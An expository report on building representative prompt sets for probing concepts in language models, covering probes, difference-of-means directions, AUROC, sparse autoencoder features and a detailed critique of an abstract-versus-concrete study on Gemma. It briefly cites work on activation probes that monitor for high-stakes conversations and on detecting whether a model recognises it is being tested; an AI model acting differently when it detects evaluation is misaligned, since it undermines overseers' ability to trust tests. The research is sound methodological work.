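# Designing representative prompt sets for probing concepts in language models

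## What a probing prompt set is and what it is meant to show

A probing prompt set is a collection of texts, each labeled for whether it expresses some concept. Researchers feed these texts to a language model to find out how the model represents that concept, which can be anything that can be defined precisely in writing, such as "true", "concrete" or "high-stakes". The model turns each text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and the researchers look for patterns in them that distinguish texts that express the concept from those that don't.

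Some researchers probe language models out of curiosity about how they work, and others want a practical tool. For example, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built a probe that takes little compute and uses a model's activations to flag conversations that might lead to significant harm. For both purposes, the result depends on which texts are in the prompt set.

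### From a text to an activation

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built a set of texts for the concept of ambition. One text reads: "I aim to reach a million followers this year," announced Jake confidently. Its partner, labelled "absent", reads: "I need the followers to see this," posted Sarah with certainty.

Llama-3-8B, the model they report on most fully, first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of 4,096 numbers. Then 32 layers update the lists in turn. Each layer adds to the numbers in a token's list, partly using information from other tokens. A token's activation at a given layer is its list after that layer's update.

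A sentence of fifteen tokens therefore produces 480 activations (fifteen tokens times 32 layers), and a probe usually uses one activation per text. Researchers tend to pick the layer by trying several. They usually pick the last token, because a model of this type computes each token's activation from that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can draw on the whole text. Abdelwahab and colleagues saw this in their results, where accuracy on the last token was close to 50%, or chance, before the first layer and well over 50% in the layers after that. The main alternative to using the last token is to average the activations of all the tokens.

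Whether it is better to read the last token or all tokens depends on the concept and the model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the last token separated true from false answers, and positive from negative reviews, better than taking the highest score over all tokens. For high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues found that the last token did consistently poorly and methods that used every token did best, probably because the clues to what is at stake are scattered through a conversation. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which looks for signs that a model recognises a test, the last token worked in five models but was near chance in most layers of a sixth. So if a prompt set seems to show nothing, the reason may only be that the probe read the wrong position.

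### From activations to a direction or a probe

Once every text has its activation, the simplest thing to do is subtract. Let μ₁ be the average activation of the texts with the concept and μ₀ the average of the texts without it. The difference of means is

d = μ₁ − μ₀

A direction d is a vector in activation space that researchers take to stand for the concept. They score a new activation h by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in d and adding up the products (the dot product, d·h). A high score means the activation lies far towards the concept's side.

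A probe is a small classifier that learns to read the concept from activations. The usual one is linear, with the score

s = w·h + b

where training picks the weights w and the offset b so that the two groups fall on opposite sides of zero. Logistic regression, the commonest version, also turns s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

The difference of means and the classifier can give different directions, as in an invented example with four activations of two numbers each. The texts with the concept have activations (3, 0) and (7, 4), which average to (5, 2). Those without it have (1, 0) and (5, 4), which average to (3, 2). The difference of means is therefore (2, 0). For the classifier, w = (1, −1) and b = −2 give the line that leaves the widest gap between the groups.

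| Activation h | Concept | Direction score, d·h | Classifier score, w·h + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | present | 6 | 1 |
| (7, 4) | present | 14 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | absent | 2 | −1 |
| (5, 4) | absent | 10 | −1 |

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) uses a natural cut-off for the direction, the score of the point halfway between the two means. Here that point is (4, 2) and its score is 8, which misclassifies two of the four texts. The classifier gets all four right, giving the texts that have the concept a 0.73 probability of having it and the others 0.27.

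To see what went wrong with the direction, suppose the second number tracks the length of the text. Its average is the same in both groups, so the difference of means gives it no weight. But long texts also have a higher first number, whatever their label, and the classifier has learned to subtract that effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that, in general, the difference of means uses only the centres of the two groups, while logistic regression fits all the training activations. Still, the classifier isn't the better choice for every job. Researchers also use directions for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. For truthfulness and sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker found that the directions that steered best were closer to the difference of means than the directions that read the concept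 best were.

The classifier's perfect record means little, though, because with 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear classifier can almost always split a few hundred texts perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore score a probe on texts they kept out of its training. Abdelwahab and colleagues set aside 20% of their examples for this. They also trained probes on shuffled labels to check whether accuracy on the real labels collapsed.

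Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hanley and McNeil (1982), writing about medical images, showed that this area equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a probe, it is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it, with ties counted as half. Suppose three texts with the concept score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.6 and 0.2. The text with the concept scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the table above, the direction has an AUROC of 0.75 and the classifier has 1.

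AUROC is convenient because it needs no cut-off, but a high value can hide a low detection rate at a strict cut-off. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues averaged more than 0.95 on their development data. When they set the cut-off so that only 1% of low-stakes conversations were flagged, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. AUROC also depends on the prompt set, because the "randomly chosen" texts in its definition come from the researcher's own set. Easier negatives raise the AUROC even when the model stays the same.

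Researchers also use prompt sets to find which features of a sparse autoencoder respond to a chosen concept, for example to abstract prompts and not to concrete ones. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large stock. Each direction is called a feature, and its weight for a given token measures how active it is there. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) applies the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers do not choose the concepts in advance, but name each feature afterwards from the texts that activate it. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat every such name as a hypothesis that still needs testing. They also warn that an inactive feature does not show that the information is missing, since training can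 spread one concept over several features.

### A few hundred texts standing for countless others

Prompt sets are often small. The direction in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* comes from 16 pairs of prompts. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) has an AI agent write 25 pairs for whatever concept it needs, such as "The doctor said she would call back" paired with the same sentence using "he". Yet the conclusions are about evaluation or gender in general, which occur in more texts than anyone could collect. Keeping some texts out of training does not solve this sampling problem, because the held-out texts usually come from the same writer with the same habits.

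Psychologists ran into this problem decades ago. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964 and Herbert Clark made famous in 1973. Suppose people type nouns and verbs equally fast. One experimenter draws some nouns and some verbs, tests a group of people, and finds that they type the nouns significantly faster. Another draws different words and finds the verbs significantly faster. Both could get the same results again with new participants if they kept the same word lists, because the differences come from the particular words they drew. Clark called the mistake of generalizing from those words to all nouns and verbs the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. According to *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), psychologists responded by adopting statistical models that treat the words, like the participants,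 as a random sample.

The fallacy is easy to commit with language models because small changes to a prompt can greatly change the results. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, how many times "mango" appeared in a list of twenty mangos and peaches. It was right in 48.2% of 500 trials. An equally plain rewording of the question raised its accuracy to 76.2%. With the original wording, replacing the fruit with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered it to 29.6%. The standard margin of error for 500 trials is about four percentage points, but it accounts only for chance variation in the lists. A model's activations have the same weakness as its answers. Noël (2026) found in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* that directions for one concept differ widely with the wording around it.

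The mango experiment varied the things in the list and the phrasing of the question, and it helps to distinguish the two. In a prompt set, an item is the content that carries the concept, such as the word "limestone" in a study of concreteness, or a particular medical question in a study of high stakes. A frame is the wording around the item, such as "Tell me about ...". A kind is a type of text in which the concept occurs. For example, McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on kinds including medical notes, records of a model using software tools, and texts about mental health, and a high-stakes moment looks quite different in each.

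A prompt set samples items, frames and kinds, and it has a separate sample size for each. Four hundred nouns in "Tell me about ..." make four hundred items, one frame and one kind. Twenty nouns in twenty frames also make four hundred prompts, but they support rather different conclusions. Even a large set can cover few kinds. The ambition set has 11,854 examples, with settings that range from the workplace to social media. Its frames are very varied because each pair imitates one of 30,000 passages from English books. But every example is a passage of one to three sentences about people, so a study that used only this set would sample one kind, or not much more.

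### What "representative" means

People often ask for a representative sample without saying what they mean. Around 1980, the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller sorted the uses of the term into six, and Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, found the same confusion in papers on AI. One of the six uses is to praise one's own data without evidence. The two that matter most for prompt sets are the miniature, which has the same proportions as the population, and coverage, which requires every relevant part of the population to be present in any proportion.

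For rare kinds of prompt, matching the proportions of real traffic conflicts with covering every kind well. If one message in two hundred is a command that could delete a database, a set of two hundred prompts with the same proportions contains only one such command, too few to learn anything from. A set built for coverage might contain fifty, but its average score is then a poor guide to ordinary traffic.

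*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) explains that a survey sample need not give everyone the same chance of selection, as long as the researcher knows the chances and uses them to weight the results. This idea goes back to Jerzy Neyman's work in 1934. From here on, this report calls a prompt set representative when it covers the texts that the conclusion is about, in known proportions.

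Suppose 80% of a monitor's traffic is medical notes, 15% is tool use and 5% is talk about mental health, and the test set has a hundred texts of each. The probe labels 95%, 80% and 60% of them correctly. The plain average is 78%. Weighted by traffic, it is 0.80 × 95 + 0.15 × 80 + 0.05 × 60 = 91%. The higher figure is the one to expect in use, and the 60% is the one to worry about, and a researcher who knows the proportions can report both. (The trick works for the share of correct labels. An AUROC over mixed traffic also compares texts of different kinds with each other, so averaging the separate AUROCs won't give it.)

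A prompt set can only be representative of a stated population, which should be specific enough for a reader to check the claim. "High-stakes text" is too vague, but "the English messages that patients send to this hospital's chatbot" is specific enough. A set that represents those messages well could still be useless for a coding assistant. *Representation*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes the standard cautionary example, the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936. The magazine wanted to know about American voters but drew its ten million names mostly from telephone directories and car registrations. Survey researchers call such a list a "sampling frame" (unrelated to "frame" in the sense of wording). The gap between the list and the population is called coverage error, and it distorts the results when the people missing from the list differ from those on it.

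For a monitor, the population is the traffic it will run on, and researchers can get the proportions of each kind of prompt from logs. No such logs exist for a claim about how a model represents truth in general, so the researcher has to list the kinds of prompt, choose their proportions and publish both for readers to challenge.

Building a prompt set starts with a written definition of the concept and of the texts the conclusion is about. The builder then draws examples from sources that cover those texts and varies the wording around them (the frames). The builder also adds counterexamples, which are texts that look like the concept but lack it, or have it without looking like it. The builder can sensibly set the size only after these steps, because it has to be given as the number of items, frames and kinds of text. The set is then tested on kinds of text it left out, and the builder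 quite often has to go back to the definition as a result. The final report gives the proportions along with the score.

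## How hand-written prompts miss parts of a concept

An independent researcher ran a study of abstract and concrete words twice, which makes it a useful example of what a small hand-written prompt set can get wrong. The first round had ten prompts per category. After a reader asked how much the results depended on the wording, the researcher put the same words into different prompts for the second round. Both rounds used Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model.

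An earlier experiment tested whether GPT-2 represents politically controversial subjects differently from other subjects, using twenty prompts such as "Socialism is" and "Cloning is". The activations formed groups, but these separated social and abstract subjects from physical things, so the next study examined abstract and concrete words.

### Ten prompts on each side

A typical abstract prompt in the first Gemma study was "A nuance of the debate over immigration policy is". A typical concrete one was "One of the molecules that makes up limestone is". The researcher had lengthened the prompts because the word "is" seemed to make short ones like "Limestone is" too similar to each other. But the abstract prompts were now about debates and the concrete ones about composition, so a difference in activations could come from the nouns, the wording around them or both.

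The researcher compared the two sides by their sparse autoencoder features. The autoencoder is from the collection described in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) and has about 16,000 features. Each feature has a threshold below which its weight becomes exactly zero, so most features have zero weight for any given token. A feature counts as active if its weight is above zero.

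To measure how much two sets of active features have in common, the researcher used the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the abstract prompts activate five features and the concrete prompts activate six, with two features in common. Then the prompts activate 5 + 6 − 2 = 9 distinct features, and J = 2/9, or about 0.22. J ranges from 0, when the two sets of features have nothing in common, to 1, when they are identical.

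At layer 15, about 85% of the way through the model, the overlap between the features for abstract and concrete prompts was 0.102. If the two sets were equally large, each shared about 19% of its features with the other. At layer 5, they had shared nearly half. The overlap was 0.28 to 0.29 for positive against negative prompts and for animate against inanimate ones. Because abstract and concrete prompts overlapped less than these, the researcher concluded that the distinction between abstract and concrete was one of the main ones the model uses to organise information.

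The feature labels suggest a simpler explanation, which is that at least some of the separation probably came from the prompt frames. The labels on the abstract side included "qualification" and "problems", and those on the concrete side included "composition" and "geology". A prompt that begins "A nuance of the debate over" is about qualifications and problems whatever noun comes next, and a prompt about the molecules in something is about composition.

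### The same words in other prompts

In the second round, the researcher put each of the same twenty words into five frames. One was the original frame for the word's category, and the other four were the same for both categories: "Limestone is", "Describe limestone:", "Tell me about limestone" and "The concept of limestone". The researcher also ran each word alone and collected about 280 Wikipedia sentences containing the words.

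| Prompts | Number of texts | Token read | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 20 | "is" | 0.102 |
| Second round, original frames | 20 | "is" | 0.059 |
| Four plainer frames | 20 each | "is", the colon or the noun | about 0.17 to 0.24 |
| Single words | 20 | the word | 0.154 |
| Wikipedia sentences | about 280 | the noun | 0.325 |

The mean over the five frames was 0.169, so the four plainer frames averaged about 0.20, more than three times the figure for the original frames. The researcher reasonably concluded that the original frames had exaggerated the separation but had not created all of it.

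The two results for the original frames also differ (0.102 and 0.059), although the model, layer and words were the same. The concrete example in the second round, "One of the components of limestone is", no longer mentions molecules. If that small rewording caused the drop, the overlap is even more sensitive to wording than the comparison of frames suggests.

Next, the researcher looked for features that stayed biased toward concrete or abstract prompts when the frame changed. A feature counted as biased if its mean activation on one type of prompt was at least 50 and at least twice that on the other, and as robust if it was biased in four or more of the five frames. The researcher found 57 robust concrete features, 33 of them biased in all five frames, but only 18 robust abstract ones, 4 of them biased in all five. The researcher took this to mean that the model represents concrete things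 in much the same way whatever the surrounding words, while its representation of abstract ideas depends more on context.

That could be true, but the test favours features tied to a single word. It changed the frames while keeping the same words, so any feature that responds to one particular word will look robust. One of the robust concrete features is labelled "blood", which is one of the ten concrete words. A feature that reaches 500 for "blood" and stays at zero for the other nineteen words averages 50 over the ten concrete words and 0 over the other ten, which is enough to qualify. So the 57 and the 18 may only show that the model has more single-word features for physical nouns than for words like "governance".

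The researcher looked up the robust features on Neuronpedia, a website that describes what activates each one, and judged that roughly 30% reflected incidental properties of the chosen words. One responded to the letter m, which several of the concrete words contain. Among the abstract features, those for AI and gender seemed to be about topics rather than abstractness. More frames would not have removed these features, because "limestone" has an m in every frame. Excluding them leaves about 40 concrete features and 12 or 13 abstract ones.

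With single words the overlap was 0.154, so the two sides separate even without a frame. But the correlation between how features leaned for single words and how they leaned in full prompts was only 0.211, so one set of biases accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. The researcher interpreted this to mean that the model keeps the distinction but uses different features for single words and full prompts. The results would also look roughly like this if any two lists of unrelated words had little overlap.

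The correlation was 0.384 for the ten words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "lim" + "estone", and 0.080 for the ten single-token words. The researcher attributed the difference to how many meanings the words have. Some single-token words, such as "justice", "bridge" and "trunk", have several meanings, and the model needs a sentence to determine which one applies, whereas "limestone" and "bioethics" have only one.

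Even a noun like "roof" isn't reliably a concrete item unless a sentence makes its meaning clear. In *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, Ghosh and Jiang (2026) had GPT-5.1 write a literal and a figurative sentence for each of 600 very concrete nouns. For example, a storm damages a roof in one sentence, and a new policy puts a roof on salaries in the other. They had already trained a small network on Wikipedia sentences to predict a noun's concreteness from a language model's activations. On 500 of the pairs, its predictions were on average above the noun's usual rating for the literal sentences and below it for the figurative ones. This gap appeared as early as the second layer.

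The Gemma study grouped its words by number of tokens and did not count their meanings. Words that take several tokens also tend to be rarer, and their earlier tokens give the model context that a single-token word on its own lacks. In "limestone", for example, the model processes "estone" after "lim". Testing single-token words that have only one meaning would help distinguish these explanations.

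### How low is a low overlap?

The researcher's main conclusion was that the distinction between abstract and concrete is real because it remained through every change of prompt. That is fair for changes of frame with these twenty words. But all the tests, including the Wikipedia test, used the same twenty words, so they can't show whether other abstract and concrete words would separate too.

The overlaps are also hard to compare with each other, because the Jaccard figure depends on how many texts and features go into it. Suppose each feature has a 1% chance of being active in any text, abstract or concrete, so that the categories do not differ at all. The chance that a feature is active in at least one of n texts is

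q = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

and the overlap between two such groups of n texts is about q/(2 − q). With ten texts on each side, q is 9.6% and the overlap is 0.05, lower than anything in the table. With 140 on each side, q is 76% and the overlap is 0.61. Real features are much less uniform than this, so the numbers are only illustrative. But they show that a handful of texts can give a very low overlap with no difference between the categories, and that adding texts raises it. The Wikipedia test had about fourteen times as many texts as the others, so its 0.325 doesn't necessarily mean that the separation is weaker in natural text.

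High overlaps can mislead for the same reason. In *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*, Wu and Zhu (2026) found a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.906 between the sets of features active in different tasks. They warn that combining many messages into each set may have inflated this figure, since only 50 features were ever active. They call for comparing it with the overlap expected by chance between sets of the same size.

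A difference in size between the two sets also limits their Jaccard overlap. The original frames activated only 90 features on the abstract side, against 244 to 288 for the plainer frames, probably because prompts that share most of their words activate many of the same features. If the concrete side had 250 active features, including all 90 of the abstract ones, the overlap would still be only 90/250, or 0.36. Biologists face the same problem when they compare the species of two regions. *Optimising Regionalisation Techniques*, on the plants of South Africa's Cape, compares Jaccard with Simpson's measure, which is less sensitive to differences in size. In its similarity form, Simpson's measure divides the number of shared species by the size of the smaller set. For the feature sets above, the same calculation would give 90/90, or 1.

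All 75 robust features were also active in the Wikipedia sentences, but each had about 280 chances to be active and needed only one. A feature with a 1% chance per sentence would pass 94% of the time. For comparison, the autoencoders that McDougall and colleagues trained for this model aim for between 10 and 150 active features per token, so an average feature would be active on between 0.06% and 0.9% of tokens. The robust features should be active more often than that in these sentences, because the researcher picked them for responding to words that the sentences contain. Interpreting this result requires a base rate, such as the share of non-robust features that were also active in the Wikipedia sentences. It also matters whether the robust features still favoured the same side, which the researcher had not checked.

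The Wikipedia test changed the token as well as the text. The earlier tests used the last token, while this one used the noun, wherever it stood in the sentence. At the noun, the model has not yet processed the words that follow. Using the noun in every condition would have made the results easier to compare.

The confidence interval is also odd, because it runs from 0.264 to 0.315 and excludes the estimate of 0.325. The researcher computed it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing sentences at random from the sample, with repeats, and recalculating the overlap each time. Because of the repeats, each draw contains only about 63% of the distinct sentences. Fewer sentences activate fewer features, which lowers the overlap. The researcher noticed this bias and thought it harmless. The single-word interval, 0.113 to 0.170, is also shifted down relative to its estimate of 0.154. Even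 without the bias, the interval would be too narrow for the general claim, since redrawing the same sentences doesn't measure how the overlap varies across words.

In the first round, the researcher treated 0.28 to 0.29 as the mark of a weak distinction. The Wikipedia figure is above that, but the researcher compared it with 0.5 instead. The value 0.5 has no special significance. For two sets of equal size, it means that each shares two thirds of its features with the other.

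### The missing comparison

The study does not give the overlap *within* each category. If ten abstract words share few features with each other, we would expect them to share few with ten concrete words too.

Overlaps within a category are probably low, even for a single noun. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) put nouns into the frame "This is a ..." and added one to five adjectives. In their main results, which use the same model and an autoencoder of the same width, the adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the features that had been active on the noun. If the number of active features stays the same, losing 60% gives an overlap of 0.25. The overlap between "shovel" and "yellow, rusty shovel" can apparently be lower than the overlap between abstract and concrete words in the Wikipedia test.

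The comparison would be easy to run. It would split the ten abstract words into two groups of five and calculate the overlap between the groups, then do the same for the concrete words. Each category has only 126 possible splits, so a computer can try them all. It would also calculate the overlap between five random abstract words and five random concrete ones, so that every comparison uses the same number of words. If the overlap is about 0.40 within categories and 0.15 between them, the category makes a difference beyond the individual words. If it is about 0.17 within categories, most of the apparent separation comes from differences between individual words. All the prompts for a word have to stay in the same group, because two prompts about limestone share features even when their frames differ.

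A related check is to shuffle the labels. There are 92,378 ways to divide twenty words into two groups of ten, and the true division should give a lower overlap than nearly all of them. This only works if both categories use the same frames, since otherwise the shuffled groups would mix frames as well as words. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, make the general case for testing Jaccard overlaps against chance, which they say biologists seldom do.

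*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how much difference such a baseline can make. The paper counts a feature of its new type of autoencoder as novel if no feature of an ordinary autoencoder is active on similar enough tokens, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.1 as the cut-off. In one setting, 68% of the features were novel, but the same test also gave 68% for two ordinary autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point.

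### Common failures of hand-written sets

The biggest problem with the abstract and concrete prompts is that each category stays close to one topic. The abstract words the researcher names are immigration policy, censorship, governance, privacy, inequality, justice and bioethics, which are all public issues, perhaps because the project began with political controversy. The concrete words include limestone, granite, volcano and atmosphere, which belong to earth science. Comparing random halves of each list would not solve this. Two halves of the abstract list would overlap because both are about politics, and the result would look like evidence for abstractness. A fairer set would include abstract words unrelated to politics, such as "patience" and "subtraction", and concrete political words, such as "passport" and "ballot box".

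Other studies have found evidence that language models do represent concreteness. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and Wiebers, 2025) compared people's judgments of how close nouns are in meaning with the representations in language models. The two agreed significantly, and concreteness accounted for a substantial part of the agreement. Ghosh and Jiang used 25,000 Wikipedia sentences in four larger models and found that later layers largely reduce concreteness to a single direction. They chose nouns from a large list that people had rated for concreteness and took at most twenty sentences per noun, so their sentences are much less likely to share a narrow topic. The Gemma study's conclusion may well be true, even though its prompts could not establish it.

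If each category has its own frame, as in the first round, the frame can be mistaken for the concept. Using the same frame for every prompt makes the comparison between categories fair, but the result may hold only for that wording. Ghosh and Jiang used the same frame throughout. After each sentence, they asked the model to rate how concrete the noun was, and they read the activation at the end of the question. Their direction is therefore good evidence about a model that has just been asked about concreteness, but weaker evidence about one that comes across the noun while doing something else.

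People who write prompts by hand also tend to choose typical examples, because those come to mind first. Someone who lists birds will think of a robin before a penguin, and someone who writes high-stakes messages will probably think of chest pain before a command that deletes a database. This matters because the examples people find typical may not be central for the model. Bolik and colleagues ranked the members of categories such as "bird" by how many active features each shared with the category's name, and the rankings had essentially no correlation with people's judgments of typicality. A writer's sense of a good example is therefore a poor guide to which examples represent the rest of the category.

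Some prompt sets include only clear cases from both ends of a scale. A set for concreteness might include "limestone" and "inequality" but leave out the many words that are neither plainly concrete nor plainly abstract. In *Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings*, Knupleš, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde compared 500 very abstract nouns, 500 very concrete nouns and 500 from the middle of a five-point scale. People agree strongly about extreme cases, such as "cat", and much less about words in the middle. Leaving out the middle makes labelling easier and usually raises the score, and larger studies do it too. For example, Ghosh and Jiang computed their direction using only nouns rated 2 or lower, or 4 or higher.

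Using only clear cases is sensible for finding a direction, but risky for a probe that has to work on ordinary text, because nothing in the set shows where the boundary should be. A probe trained on heart attacks and cake recipes has no training examples like someone asking whether to take a second dose of a painkiller. Knupleš and colleagues suggest refining or filtering the middle words before using them. But a monitor will encounter borderline cases even if its builder filtered them out, so its test set should include them and record how much the raters disagreed.

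## Listing what the concept covers and drawing examples from it

Many of these failures start before anyone writes a prompt. To avoid them, the builder defines the concept, lists what it covers, and then draws examples from an outside source by a fixed rule.

### The definition and the coverage list

A good definition lets two people label the same text separately and agree. The rater instructions in *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*, by Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman, come close. They define a concrete word as one that refers to something people can experience directly through the senses or through action. They also give a practical test, that the easiest way to explain a concrete word is to point or demonstrate. Someone can explain "jump" by jumping but needs other words to explain "justice".

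The raters did not quite follow their instructions. The instructions name hearing as one of the senses, yet "deafening" averaged 1.41 and "noisy" 1.69 on a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). Someone who uses these ratings as labels is therefore studying what people call concrete rather than what the definition covers. Either is fair to study, as long as the definition and the labels match. It helps to label a small sample by hand from the definition and look at every disagreement before collecting more.

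The coverage list breaks the definition into parts that a builder can sample. For "concrete", it could include things people see (limestone), hear (thunder), smell (smoke), taste (salt) and do (jumping). For "abstract", Brysbaert and colleagues mention a proposal that narrower classes, such as words for mental states, emotions and mathematics, are the ones that matter psychologically. The public issues in the Gemma study would be another entry on the list for "abstract".

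Abdelwahab and colleagues defined each of their four concepts and gave the definitions both to the model that wrote the examples and to the people who checked the labels. They also used a list of settings, changing the setting every five examples. The eleven they name include the workplace, sports, politics and social media, but not family life, where a good deal of envy starts. That gap is much easier to spot in the list than in the 15,350 examples of the envy set.

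### Why memory is a poor source

The obvious way to fill in such a list is to think of examples. When people list members of a category, they tend to name typical ones first, as the psychologist Eleanor Rosch reports in *Principles of Categorization*. They also agree closely on how typical each member is, even when they disagree about where the category ends. The order does not seem to be only a result of people meeting typical members more often. When Rosch and her colleagues taught people invented categories and controlled how often each member appeared, people still named the most typical members first and most often.

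An experiment in *Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) suggests how much a list of typical members can mislead. Rosch and Mervis took six categories, such as vehicles and fruit, and chose twenty members of each, ranging from the best example to the worst. Students had ninety seconds to list each member's attributes, such as "two wheels" for a bicycle. Each attribute scored one point for every member of the category that had it, and a member's family resemblance was the sum of its attributes' scores. For example, a member whose three attributes occurred in 20, 12 and 3 members would score 35. Ranking the members by this score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by typicality, with correlations from 0.84 to 0.94.

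Typical members of a category resemble each other in many ways that membership does not require. The five most typical vehicles (car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train) had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical (horse, blimp, skates, wheelbarrow and elevator) had only 2. For fruit, the numbers were 16 and 0. If a prompt set uses only the first five vehicles, and its negatives are chairs and oranges, a probe that has learned "has wheels" will get a perfect score. Adding a horse and a blimp would reveal the mistake, because they are vehicles without wheels.

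The builder may well miss the problem. When Rosch and Mervis described their results, people generally insisted that all members of a category shared many attributes, even when they could not name an attribute that had no counterexample. Rosch and Mervis suggest that these people were thinking of the best examples, which do share many attributes.

A language model may not rely on the attributes that students write down. Bolik and colleagues found a mismatch with human typicality, which is another reason to draw examples from the concept's whole range.

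Lists made from memory are still useful. In *Category production norms for 117 concrete and abstract categories*, Banks and Connell (2022) gave people in the UK sixty seconds to name as many members of a category as they could. They collected more than 2,000 members and recorded how often and how early people named each one. Someone building a prompt set can use the top of each list to predict what they would have written anyway, and make sure to draw from the bottom too.

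### Subcategories and circles

A prompt set can include both typical and untypical members of a concept and still miss a whole branch of it. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They argue that a model represents a set of categories as a polytope, which is a triangle or pyramid generalised to any number of dimensions. If "mammal", "bird" and "fish" are three corners of the polytope for animals, prompts about only mammals cover one corner, and the direction for "animal" estimated from them is partly a direction for "mammal".

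Researchers still dispute the details of this geometry. Park and colleagues also found that certain vectors in a hierarchy are at right angles to each other. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a blog post that reran parts of their analysis, reports that the right angles turn up almost everywhere, even where they should not. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a tree-like layout from how often words appear near each other, and finds the same layout in language models, though without exact right angles. Sampling every branch is sensible under either account, because subcategories lie in different places in both.

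Words also differ in specificity, which is easy to confuse with concreteness. Bolognesi (2025), in *Beyond concreteness*, repeats the example of "tree" and "black oak", which are equally concrete although "black oak" names a much narrower category. Abstract words also vary in specificity, from "religion" to "Protestantism" to "Calvinism". If all the concrete words in a set are narrow, like "limestone", and all the abstract ones are broad, like "inequality", a probe could separate them by specificity alone.

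Some concepts do not fit on a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. They call such a representation irreducible, meaning that no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible if they varied independently, because they would then be two separate one-dimensional features.

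To see why one direction is not enough, number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday and place day k on a circle of radius 1 at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, then along the direction that points at Monday, Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday score 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday score −0.22, and Thursday and Friday score −0.90. Rotating the direction slightly breaks the ties, but no direction puts all seven days in calendar order. This would not be visible in a prompt set with only two of the days. The averages of two groups always lie on a line, and those of three groups on a plane, so the set has to contain more values of the concept than the dimensions it might need.

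Engels and colleagues covered every day of the week with 49 prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is", combining the seven days with the numbers one to seven. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they replaced a day's position on the circle representing the days with another day's position and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this moved the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

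They also found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, and concluded that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with more kinds of prompt. Clock times moved a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. The days behaved like seven separate points on a circle, with nothing meaningful between them. The earlier prompts could not have shown this because they varied the time of day but included no unrelated phrase for comparison.

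### Where to draw the examples from

**Rated word lists.** Brysbaert and colleagues published concreteness ratings for 37,058 English words and 2,896 two-word expressions, with about 25 raters for each. They kept only entries that at least 85% of raters knew, so rare technical words are missing. They also left out proper names and most inflected forms, such as "runs". The main limitation is that raters saw each word on its own, so a rating can mix the word's literal and metaphorical meanings, as Reijnierse, Burgers and colleagues point out in *How polysemy affects concreteness ratings*.

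**WordNet** is a dictionary organised by meaning. McCrae, Rudnicka and Bond explain that its basic unit is the synset, a set of words that can replace each other in some context. A word with several meanings belongs to several synsets. Each synset links to broader and narrower ones, and every noun falls under "entity". Someone building a prompt set can therefore list everything under "vehicle" and draw examples at random, including vehicles that hardly anyone would think of.

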